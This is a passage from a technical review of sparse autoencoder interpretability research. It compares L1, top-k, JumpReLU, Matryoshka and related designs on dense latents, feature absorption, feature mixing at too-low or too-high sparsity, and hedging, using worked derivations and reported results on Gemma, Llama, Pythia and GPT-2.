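Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features. They classified latents only in JumpReLU autoencoders, with one width and one sparsity level per layer. They included top-k autoencoders in the removal test and the analysis of pairs, but did not study L1 autoencoders. The study therefore makes it plausible that many dense top-k latents are meaningful, but it can't show whether L1 autoencoders miss the same properties or represent them in some other way.

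### Explanation scores weighted by frequency

Smith and colleagues were more sceptical, because many of the dense latents they saw seemed uninterpretable. They argue that a researcher usually wants to know how interpretable the active latents on a piece of text are, and that the usual average answers a different question. They recommend also weighting each latent's explanation score e_i by its frequency:

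$$E_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i e_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires gives the expected score of a latent drawn at random from all firings. Suppose 990 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while ten latents each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.89. But an average token has about six active latents, five of which are among the ten frequent ones, so the weighted average is only 0.23.

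Smith and colleagues applied both averages to autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A language model described each latent, then estimated how strongly the latent fired on new sequences. The score was the rank correlation between estimated and true strengths. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and top-k autoencoders did slightly better than JumpReLU ones.

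The weighted averages were clearer. They fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs, and the Gated autoencoders had the best scores of all at low L0. Frequent latents also scored worse than rare ones at every level of sparsity. These results favour training with an L1 penalty over top-k, at least for someone who reads the active latents on ordinary text. However, they come from one layer of one model, and the comparison did not include a plain L1 autoencoder. The scores also depend on descriptions of activating text, which would miss the function of a nullspace latent or the changing subject of a context-binding one.

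### Should training penalise frequent latents?

Smith and colleagues also tried to remove dense latents from JumpReLU autoencoders by changing the sparsity penalty. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

This is close to the ordinary L0 penalty for latents much rarer than p₀, while the squared term dominates for latents much more frequent than p₀. They chose p₀ to discourage latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Penalizing only the squared frequency would have been simpler, but it penalizes rare latents too little and pushes all frequencies towards the average.

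The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU training, but still compared well with top-k and Gated autoencoders. Weighted explanation scores tended to improve. Beyond a certain point they rose with L0, unlike those of the other designs, and Smith and colleagues could not explain this rise.

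The penalty may only have split the dense latents into latents that each fire less often. Suppose p₀ is 10% and one latent fires on 40% of tokens. Leaving out λ, its penalty is 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2. If four latents with the same decoder direction each fire on a different quarter of those tokens, their total penalty is 4 × 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. L0 and the reconstruction stay the same, so training can cut the penalty by 60% without making anything more interpretable. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the same could be happening in Gated autoencoders. The Gemma comparison is consistent with this, because Gated autoencoders had fewer latents above 10% but sometimes more above 1%.

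A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes describing this experiment, objected that dense latents might be basis directions for real dense subspaces. If so, breaking them up could raise explanation scores while moving the dictionary further from the network's features. The commenter also saw no principled reason to care about the spread of frequencies as well as their average. One of the researchers replied that a pathology of this kind was "pretty plausible" and that they had published the penalty as an idea for others to test. Another argued that improvised training methods are fine as long as the evaluation measures what matters, but the commenter doubted that automatic explanation scores do.

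Frequency is also a poor way to decide which latents to remove, because it depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for language-specific latents among those that fire on over 10% of tokens in at least one language. A latent that fires on half of French tokens and on no others would have a frequency of 50% in a French corpus but 0.5% in one that is 1% French. The penalty would apply to this latent in the first corpus but not in the second, although it represents the same thing in both.

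Comparing subspaces could help settle the dispute. If the latents that replace the dense ones span the same subspace, the penalty has only divided the dense latents' activity among them. If they do not, researchers could remove the missing directions from the language model's activations and measure the effect on its predictions. A large effect would mean the penalty had discarded something the model uses.

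## Do top-k autoencoders absorb and split features less than L1 ones?

At the same L0, top-k autoencoders probably absorb features less than L1 autoencoders, though they still absorb some. Nearly all the evidence on absorption comes from one spelling task. It is unclear whether top-k autoencoders also split features less, because the main studies of splitting do not compare the two methods.

Absorption is a problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not fire on "short", and they named the problem absorption. A researcher who looked only at the passages that activate this latent would not notice that it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, because a user needs to know that these fire whenever the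 bias or deception occurs.

### The incentive to absorb

Suppose a network represents a general feature a ("starts with S") and a specific feature b ("the word short") as unit vectors at right angles, and b occurs only together with a. An autoencoder could learn one latent for each feature, and both would fire on "short". It could also learn a latent along a + b that fires only on "short". The general latent must then not fire on that word. An encoder direction of a − b achieves this because its dot product is 1 with a and 0 with a + b.

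| Code for a token containing a + b | Active latents | L1 sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbing latent | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

After absorption, neither latent cleanly represents a single feature. The general latent has the right decoder direction but fails to fire on some inputs where its feature is present. The specific latent fires on the right word, but its decoder direction blends two features.

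The L1 penalty favours even a small amount of absorption. Let δ be the share of a that the specific latent has taken over, so that its decoder direction points along b + δa and the general latent fires at only 1 − δ on "short". With decoder columns of length one, the L1 sum on that word is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a decoder whose columns can have any length, where the sum falls from 2 to 1.

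Partial absorption has no advantage in a top-k autoencoder as long as both latents stay among the k active ones, because the number of active latents and the error don't change. Full absorption frees one of the k slots, which helps only if a latent for another feature can fill it. Suppose a token also contains a third feature c at strength 1. With k = 2, separate latents can represent only two of the three features and leave an error of 1, while the absorbing latent and a latent for c represent all three. With k = 3, both codes have zero error, so absorption has no advantage.

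Training can also move gradually towards absorption when k is too small for all the relevant latents to be active. If the general latent drops out of the top k on "short", the remaining error is a, and the gradient turns the specific latent's decoder direction towards a.

We can compare the size of the two incentives at the same L0. With orthonormal directions, an L1 latent fires when its score exceeds λ/2, and a batch top-k latent fires when its score exceeds that of the strongest rejected latent, r. Setting λ = 2r therefore gives both the same cutoff. An active L1 latent of true strength s adds λs − λ²/4 to the loss, counting both penalty and shrinkage error. Replacing two latents of strength 1 with one of strength 1.41 lowers the L1 loss by

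$$(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} \approx 1.17r - r^2$$

In batch top-k, the freed place goes to the strongest rejected latent, which lowers the error by r².

| Cutoff r, relative to the strength of a and b | Gain from absorption, L1 | Gain from absorption, batch top-k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

L1 encourages absorption more than top-k does unless the two features are barely above the cutoff. So L1 autoencoders should absorb more at the same L0, especially for strong features. Both methods should absorb less as L0 rises, because the cutoff falls and a freed place improves reconstruction less.

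Absorption should also increase with width. A latent for "short" can't absorb anything unless the dictionary has room for it, and a narrow dictionary may not. Each additional specific latent can add another case where the general latent fails to fire. If specific latents eventually cover every case, the general latent never fires and the feature has split completely, so the same incentive drives both absorption and this kind of splitting.

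### Absorption in toy data

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data with four orthogonal features and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent represented the sum of the two features' directions. The two independent features were unaffected.

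Absorption was only partial when the strength of the common feature varied. A single latent along a + b has a fixed ratio between the two features, so the general latent has to correct the reconstruction. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22. When the common feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. Partial absorption also appeared when the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

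A batch top-k autoencoder with k = 2 showed clear absorption without any L1 penalty when trained on 12 orthogonal features. Ten of the features occurred independently, each with probability 0.15. The other two were a general feature, which occurred with probability 0.4, and a specific feature, which accompanied the general one 60% of the time.

The derivation predicts this, because the average input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the available places. Absorption lowers the number of latents needed to 1.9, which fits within the limit. The experiment therefore shows that top-k autoencoders absorb when places are scarce, but it doesn't test whether they stop when there are enough places.

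Toy results also depend on the setup. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports different outcomes from earlier accounts for plain L1 autoencoders on nested features. One possible reason is that about eight features are active at once, more than in many toy datasets. Another is its stricter test of success, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between a latent and its feature.

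### The first-letter test

Testing for absorption in a real language model requires a general feature whose presence on each token is known. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates words starting with that letter from all others. They used this direction as a stand-in for the true feature.

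In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a latent closely matched the probe for S and detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but another latent, which fires on variants of that word, did. The second latent had about a fifth of the first one's cosine similarity with the probe but fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

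The researchers then set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. This effect disappeared when they removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction, so the model was using the absorbed part of the latent to spell the word.

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on the best single latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one autoencoder, one latent fired on words starting with a capital L and another on words starting with a lower-case l, and using both raised F1 by about 0.08. They do not consider such a split harmful in itself, since a researcher can easily identify both latents.

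To measure absorption, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents, including split ones, stay silent. They counted a case of absorption if zeroing some other latent had the largest effect on the spelling, exceeded the next-largest effect by at least 1.0, and that latent had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is

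$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If the probe correctly classified 1,000 words starting with S, the main latents missed 120 of them, and 50 of those met the criteria, the rate would be 5%. This measure is conservative because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer.

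In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, splitting and absorption both increased as L0 fell, and absorption also increased with width. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, so we cannot tell from them whether top-k or L1 autoencoders absorb more. Chanin and colleagues also trained small sets of L1 autoencoders on two other language models and top-k autoencoders on one of them. They found absorption in all of these too, but they were only checking that it occurs in every design.

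At low L0, the letter latents had high precision but missed many words that started with their letter. At high L0, they caught more of these words but also fired on many that started with other letters, so closing the gaps in a latent's firing may make it somewhat less precise.

### L1 and top-k in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the first-letter test for SAEBench so that it also counts partial absorption and works at every layer. Instead of zeroing latents, they measure how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Let P_main be the total from the letter's main latents and P_abs the total from the other latents that contribute positively. If the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the activation contains, the absorption score for the word is

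$$\frac{P_{\text{abs}}}{P_{\text{abs}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. If the main latents supply 3 units out of 4 and other latents supply the remaining unit, the score is 0.25. The final result is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this score, so higher values are better.

The table summarises their findings for Gemma-2-2B.

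| Design | Absorption with about 65,000 latents | Change from 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Most of the seven designs | Worse |
| Top-k and batch top-k | Less than L1 | Worse |
| Matryoshka with batch top-k | Least, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200 | Slightly worse |

Absorption again fell as L0 rose. Karvonen and colleagues do not report a clear difference between top-k and batch top-k. The derivation does not predict one either, because in both, absorption frees a place for another feature.

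Two of the other designs also test the derivation. The p-anneal penalty starts as L1 and moves towards a count of active latents, while Gated keeps an L1 penalty throughout. For orthonormal features, a penalty on the count creates the same incentive to absorb as batch top-k with the same cutoff, so p-anneal should absorb less than Gated, and it consistently did. This suggests that the L1 penalty itself encourages absorption, and that the good result for top-k does not depend on competition between latents.

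The comparison with plain L1 is harder to interpret because the revised score may partly measure shrinkage. If a word contains one unit of the probe direction and the main latent supplies all of it, the score is zero, even if unrelated latents add another 0.1. If shrinkage lowers the main latent's contribution to 0.8, the same unrelated latents give a score of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, although no absorption has occurred. The benchmark's settings allow this because any latent with a positive contribution can count as absorbing. However, shrinkage is unlikely to explain why Gated absorbed more than p-anneal, because the Gated design avoids most of it.

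In the first release of SAEBench, top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders absorbed features much more than L1 ones, especially at low L0. The order reversed after Karvonen and colleagues retrained the L1 autoencoders. They attribute the earlier result to dead latents, which is plausible because an autoencoder with many dead latents is effectively narrower, and narrower autoencoders absorb less.

The definition of the score also changed between the two releases. The earlier definition counted a word only if the main latents failed to classify it and another latent supplied at least 40% of the probe direction. The new one adds up every positive contribution. This change could account for part of the reversal. Scoring both sets of autoencoders with both definitions would separate the effect of the definition from that of the autoencoders.

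Absorption also increases as training continues. SAEBench's final comparison controls for this by training every design on the same number of tokens.

### Does L1 still do worse at equal reconstruction?

An L1 autoencoder needs more active latents (a higher L0) to match a top-k autoencoder's reconstruction, and a higher L0 reduces absorption. The gap in absorption between the two should therefore be smaller at equal reconstruction than at equal L0.

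The difference in absorption could even disappear if the autoencoders were compared at equal reconstruction. Suppose an L1 autoencoder had an absorption score of 0.30 with 40 active latents and 0.20 with 80, and a top-k autoencoder scored 0.20 with 40. If the L1 autoencoder needed 80 active latents to match the top-k autoencoder's reconstruction, the two would then have the same absorption score. Karvonen and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The difference might also depend on the size of the autoencoders, since Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of top-k in reconstruction grows with scale.

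Matching the autoencoders on reconstruction therefore helps L1 on absorption but hurts it on explanation scores. An L1 autoencoder with a higher L0 might have a general latent with as few gaps as in a top-k autoencoder, but researchers would have more active latents to read on each token.

Absorption seems to depend more on the kind of penalty and the structure of the loss than on reconstruction error. In SAEBench, Gated autoencoders absorbed more than p-anneal ones even though they reconstructed activations better. Matryoshka autoencoders absorbed less than plain top-k and batch top-k ones, despite worse reconstruction.

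### What hierarchical autoencoders improve

SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoder differs from ordinary batch top-k mainly in its nested loss, so comparing the two shows how much absorption remains under top-k selection.

This loss penalizes absorption more heavily. Suppose the inner portion of the dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S", and only the outer portion contains a latent for "short". The word "short" contains a + b, but the inner portion cannot use the outer latent to reconstruct it. If the general latent fires, the inner portion represents a and leaves an error of 1. If absorption stops the general latent from firing, the inner error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word perfectly in both cases, so absorption raises the total loss by increasing the inner error. This increase does not occur if both latents are in the same portion.

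Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders outperformed the others by 30–40% on absorption and one other concept test. Top-k selection alone is therefore far from the best an autoencoder can do on these tests. But at an L0 above 200, Matryoshka autoencoders were often no better than the others.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent in a lower level of the tree can fire only if its parent fires. As in the Matryoshka design, the loss requires the upper levels to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. Training periodically moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

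Cao and colleagues compared Tree autoencoders with plain top-k and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2 small. All three had about 24,000 latents and used top-k activations, with an L0 between 32 and 80. The Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders split and absorbed features less than plain top-k at every level of sparsity. Unlike the Matryoshka autoencoders, the Tree autoencoders also reconstructed activations better than plain top-k, so reducing absorption does not always worsen reconstruction.

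They also tested matching pursuit autoencoders, which can use a different number of latents for each input and are also meant to learn hierarchies. These had the best reconstruction but split and absorbed features more than plain top-k autoencoders did.

The Tree design has many more dead latents than the others, which weakens its result. Karvonen and colleagues believe dead latents made absorption look low in their first L1 autoencoders. If they are right, some of Tree's improvement might come from having fewer live latents. A comparison with the same number of live latents would show whether it does.

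Forcing a parent latent to fire also doesn't guarantee that it means anything in that context. In one Tree autoencoder, a latent for words such as "today" and "weekdays" fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. A test based only on firing patterns would count the political latent as a special case of the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder directions to match the more specific concept. They found that firing patterns alone often pair unrelated latents in other autoencoder designs too.

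### Beyond spelling

All the comparisons between L1 and top-k above use the first letters of words. Anyone can check the correct answers, and a given word always has the same first letter, as "short" always starts with S. But the task covers only 26 general features, and the results vary widely from letter to letter. Features such as "mammal" or "Asia" may behave differently, because words that share a first letter usually have little else in common.

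The task also depends on how well the language model represents spelling. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, including for absorption, and suggest that a model this small represents the tested concepts less reliably. They base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B, so the finding that L1 autoencoders absorb features the most comes largely from one layer of one model.

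*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied families of meanings, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", instead of spelling. It uses "absorption" to mean that one latent for "fruit" replaces the latents for individual fruits in the dictionary, whereas in the spelling test it means that the latent for a specific word takes over part of the general direction.

Their theory assumes that each specific concept is a shared direction v plus a component of its own with length α, and that these components are at right angles to v and to each other. If n members of the family are present, separate latents reconstruct the input perfectly but incur a penalty of λn, where λ is the cost of each active latent. A single latent along v has a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²n. The single latent has the lower total cost when λ exceeds

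$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n - 1}$$

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 when two members are present and 1.25 when five are, so a shared latent more easily replaces separate ones when more members of a family appear together. Zhang and colleagues note that a penalty on each active latent is not equivalent to the fixed limit in a top-k autoencoder. But when they trained top-k autoencoders on synthetic families, the switch from separate latents to a shared one occurred within one step of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries contained both a shared latent and latents for the individual components.

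They then examined public top-k autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, using word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better the decoder directions matched the shared direction than the specific ones on average. On families not used to choose the measure, this difference followed the order the theory predicted, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not produce correlations this strong.

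This is evidence that the structure of word families affects top-k dictionaries in the predicted way. It is somewhat weakened because Zhang and colleagues preregistered a different measure and developed this one after finding that family size dominated the first. Their controls account for family size but do not jointly match the families for word frequency, decoder direction length, depth in the hierarchy and similarity between words. They examined only top-k autoencoders on Pythia-160M, so it remains unknown whether L1 autoencoders would represent the same families any worse.

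## What happens to latents when k is too small or too large?

If k is too small, a top-k autoencoder can lower its error by blending features that occur together, so training produces mixed latents. If k is too large, many different dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, and the loss does not favour the one whose latents each represent a single feature. Neither reconstruction error nor explanation scores reliably reveal these problems.

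### Two features and two latents

Suppose a network represents two features, a and b, as unit vectors at right angles. Only a appears in 30% of inputs, only b in another 30%, and both in the remaining 40%. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it appears. An autoencoder has two latents and no learned offset.

With k = 1, the error is lowest when the active latent's activation equals the inner product of the input and that latent's decoder direction, so each latent can use the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Single-feature latents then perfectly reconstruct inputs that contain one feature. On the 40% of inputs that contain both features, the autoencoder reconstructs only one of them, which gives a squared error of 1. The mean squared error is therefore 0.40.

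Now turn each latent towards the other feature by an angle t, so that one points along a cos t + b sin t and the other along b cos t + a sin t. An input with one feature then has an error of sin² t, and an input with both has an error of 1 − sin 2t. The average error is

$$E(t) = 0.6 \sin^2 t + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

The error is lowest when tan 2t = 4/3, which puts t at about 27 degrees. Each latent then has a weight of 0.89 on one feature and 0.45 on the other, and the error is 0.20. An uneven pair, with one latent staying along b and the other pointing along 0.82a + 0.57b, lowers the error to 0.12.

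With k = 2, single-feature latents reconstruct everything perfectly, but so does a pair with decoder directions b and a − 0.2b, the latter scaled to length one. This pair's encoder directions have to differ from its decoder directions. The encoder direction is a for the a − 0.2b latent and b + 0.2a for the b latent. When only a is present, the b latent therefore fires at 0.2 and adds back the missing 0.2b. With a suitable encoder, any two decoder directions work as long as a and b both lie between them.

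| k | Decoder directions of the two latents | Error | Absolute cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a; b | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89a + 0.45b; 0.45a + 0.89b | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82a + 0.57b; b | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 2 | a; b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a − 0.2b (scaled); b | 0 | 0.20 |

An L1 penalty would favour the single-feature latents over the last pair, because the single-feature latents' activations sum to 1.40 on average and the last pair's sum to 1.55. A top-k autoencoder has the same loss with either set.

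The L1 penalty also has a bias in the other direction. If the decoder directions of the two single-feature latents each turn three degrees towards the other, and the encoder adjusts to match, the L1 sum on inputs with both features falls from 2 to about 1.90. The average penalty per input falls by roughly 0.04λ, while the error rises by less than 0.002, so the turn lowers the loss if λ is above about 0.04. L1 therefore encourages slight mixing of features that often occur together, even though it discourages latents that point away from each other.

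A wider dictionary could avoid mixing at k = 1 by adding a third, composed latent along a + b, which would bring the error to zero. But 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs, so a dictionary can include latents for only a small share of the combinations.

### Mixing in trained autoencoders

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when L0 differs from the average number of features present per input, which they call the true L0. They trained batch top-k autoencoders on synthetic data with five orthogonal features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise independent.

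At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features perfectly. At 1.8, the latents for four of the features each took on a positive component of the fifth, which was positively correlated with the other four. Training had started from the correct dictionary, so the autoencoder moved away from the right answer. When the correlation was negative, the four latents took on a negative component instead. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

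Negative components would be especially confusing in a language model, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent with a negative "Harry Potter" component. Amplifying this latent to steer the model would also push the model's activations away from Harry Potter, which is unrelated to French poetry.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when k is too small. Suppose latent i fires, feature j is present, and the latent for j misses the top k. Turning latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the average error by approximately

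$$-2\varepsilon\, P\, \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where P is the probability of such a case, m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features, and the average is over these cases. Strengths are positive, so a small turn towards the missing feature always helps. All other changes in the error are proportional to ε².

The proof does not quite match the experiments. It implies that any two features that sometimes occur together in this way will mix positively, even if they are negatively correlated. In the worked example, features a and b are each present in 70% of inputs and occur together in 40%. They are negatively correlated, since independent features would occur together in 49%, yet the best latents mix them positively. In the experiments, the sign of the mixing followed the correlation, and uncorrelated features did not mix.

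The learned offset probably explains the difference, because the proof and the worked example leave it out. The offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input. A latent then lowers the error only by correcting for how far the feature's amount differs from that average when the latent fires.

### Lower error from a worse dictionary

In a larger experiment with 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the correct features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for frequent features were especially distorted. At 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

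At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88 with the same number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity are a misleading way to compare designs, because a perfect training method would look worse than one that mixes features.

This weakens the argument that top-k is better because it reconstructs more accurately at matched L0. If L0 is too low, part of that advantage could come from mixing features more effectively. The experiment did not test this because it included no L1 autoencoders, and shrinkage alone would also give L1 a higher error.

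If L0 is too low early in training, latents can also stay wrong after it is raised. When the researchers started at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. If k is uncertain, it therefore seems safer to start too high and lower it.

### How to find the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap. They measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the h decoder directions:

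$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the table above, this value is zero for single-feature latents and between 0.20 and 0.80 for the mixed pairs. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained batch top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on over 100 concept-detection tasks also peaked at about that L0. Overlap had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum.

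The measure also assumes that the network's features are nearly orthogonal. If the directions for "apple" and "banana" share a component for "fruit", some latents in a correct dictionary will overlap, and the lowest overlap may not indicate the best L0. The measure's agreement with the concept-detection tasks is reassuring because those tasks do not depend on this assumption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be around 200 to 250 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that L0 is usually set too low. This is plausible for Gemma autoencoders of similar width, but the survey also covers other models, and the right L0 depends on width. In a toy model with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at a time, but the best L0 for an autoencoder with 25 latents was about 7.6, the average number present among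 the 25 most frequent features.

If they are right, both methods were probably mixing features in many of the comparisons between L1 and top-k. Matching the two at an L0 of 40, for example, makes them equally sparse, but 40 may still be a poor choice for both.

### L1 and JumpReLU beside batch top-k

With a penalty instead of a fixed k, L0 can adjust somewhat toward the right value during training. In the worked example, the true L0 is 1.4. An L1 autoencoder with single-feature latents has this L0 for any λ between 0 and 2, because its cutoff of λ/2 then lies between the inactive scores of 0 and the active scores of 1.

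Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly found that L0 in JumpReLU autoencoders stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. They did not test an L1 penalty. In the Anthropic runs described earlier, L0 fell steeply as λ rose. An L1 penalty therefore does not seem to keep L0 near one value in real language models, where features vary in strength and overlap.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU and batch top-k autoencoders behaved similarly at low L0. Overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for batch top-k and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, overlap rose much less in the JumpReLU autoencoders, which also detected concepts better. Setting L0 too high is therefore riskier with batch top-k, while setting it too low seems to harm both designs.

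### Mixing when the dictionary is too narrow

An autoencoder can also mix features because it has too few latents in total, even if enough of them can be active. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. When two features have to share one latent, the reconstruction error is lower if the latent partly covers both than if it covers one perfectly and ignores the other. The paper treats mixing at low L0 as a version of the same problem.

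The simplest case is an autoencoder with a single latent and two features, where b occurs only together with a. Suppose 20% of inputs contain only a and 5% contain both. If the latent points along a cos t + b sin t, the average error is

$$0.20 \sin^2 t + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

The minimum is at tan 2t = 0.5, where the weight on b is 0.24 times the weight on a. This is close to the trained autoencoder, where b's component was about a quarter of a's.

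The table compares hedging with absorption, the other way in which general and specific features interfere.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Features with their own latent | One of the two | Both |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both include the other feature | Encoder excludes the specific feature; decoder stays correct |
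| Effect of more latents | Less hedging | More absorption |

A stronger L1 penalty can prevent hedging when the features are positively correlated and b sometimes occurs alone, because a latent that includes b would also fire on those inputs, which the penalty discourages. In one such experiment, hedging appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. The penalty does not help if b occurs only with a, because including b doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs. It also doesn't help if the features are negatively correlated, because the latent then includes a negative component of b, which doesn't make it fire more often.

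To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and continued training for another 250 million. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They compared the old latents' decoder directions with those in a copy trained for equally long without the extra latents, and measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. They then subtracted the result for 64 random directions.

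In one L1 autoencoder, the new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link such files. Hedging should occur when a general feature and a specific one are related in this way.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging decreased as the dictionary widened. It was much greater with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In batch top-k autoencoders, very low L0 also increased hedging, though far less than a narrow dictionary did. Hedging appeared to be greater in batch top-k autoencoders than in L1 ones, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features.

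This counts against the idea that hard competition produces cleaner latents, but the measure is indirect. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned latents tend to follow those directions. Any further change in the old latents might also follow them, and would then overlap more with the new latents than with random directions, even without hedging. A difference between L1 and batch top-k could therefore partly reflect how much their decoders were still changing.

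Matryoshka autoencoders do well on absorption, but their inner portions hedge more because, like narrow autoencoders, they must reconstruct the input with few latents. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of these portions in the loss, making each level count 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This improved the results for splitting and two concept tests over both the ordinary Matryoshka design and plain batch top-k, while absorption remained low.

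### Why explanation scores favour a small k

Gao and colleagues found that short text patterns explained latents best in autoencoders with many latents and a small k. But increasing k helped in another way. It concentrated the effect that removing a single latent had on GPT-2's predictions on fewer tokens, though this trend reversed at k = 512.

SAEBench's explanation scores also tend to be higher at low L0, and Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their other measures depend strongly on sparsity. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) used the same type of score on Gemma-2-2B and found that both top-k and batch top-k latents scored lower at k = 128 than at k = 32.

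The same pattern appears in vision models. *Beyond the Hard Budget* scores each latent by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to strong activations. For top-k autoencoders trained on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the average score fell from 0.498 at k = 32 to 0.424 at k = 128. For a supervised vision transformer, it fell from 0.346 to 0.155.

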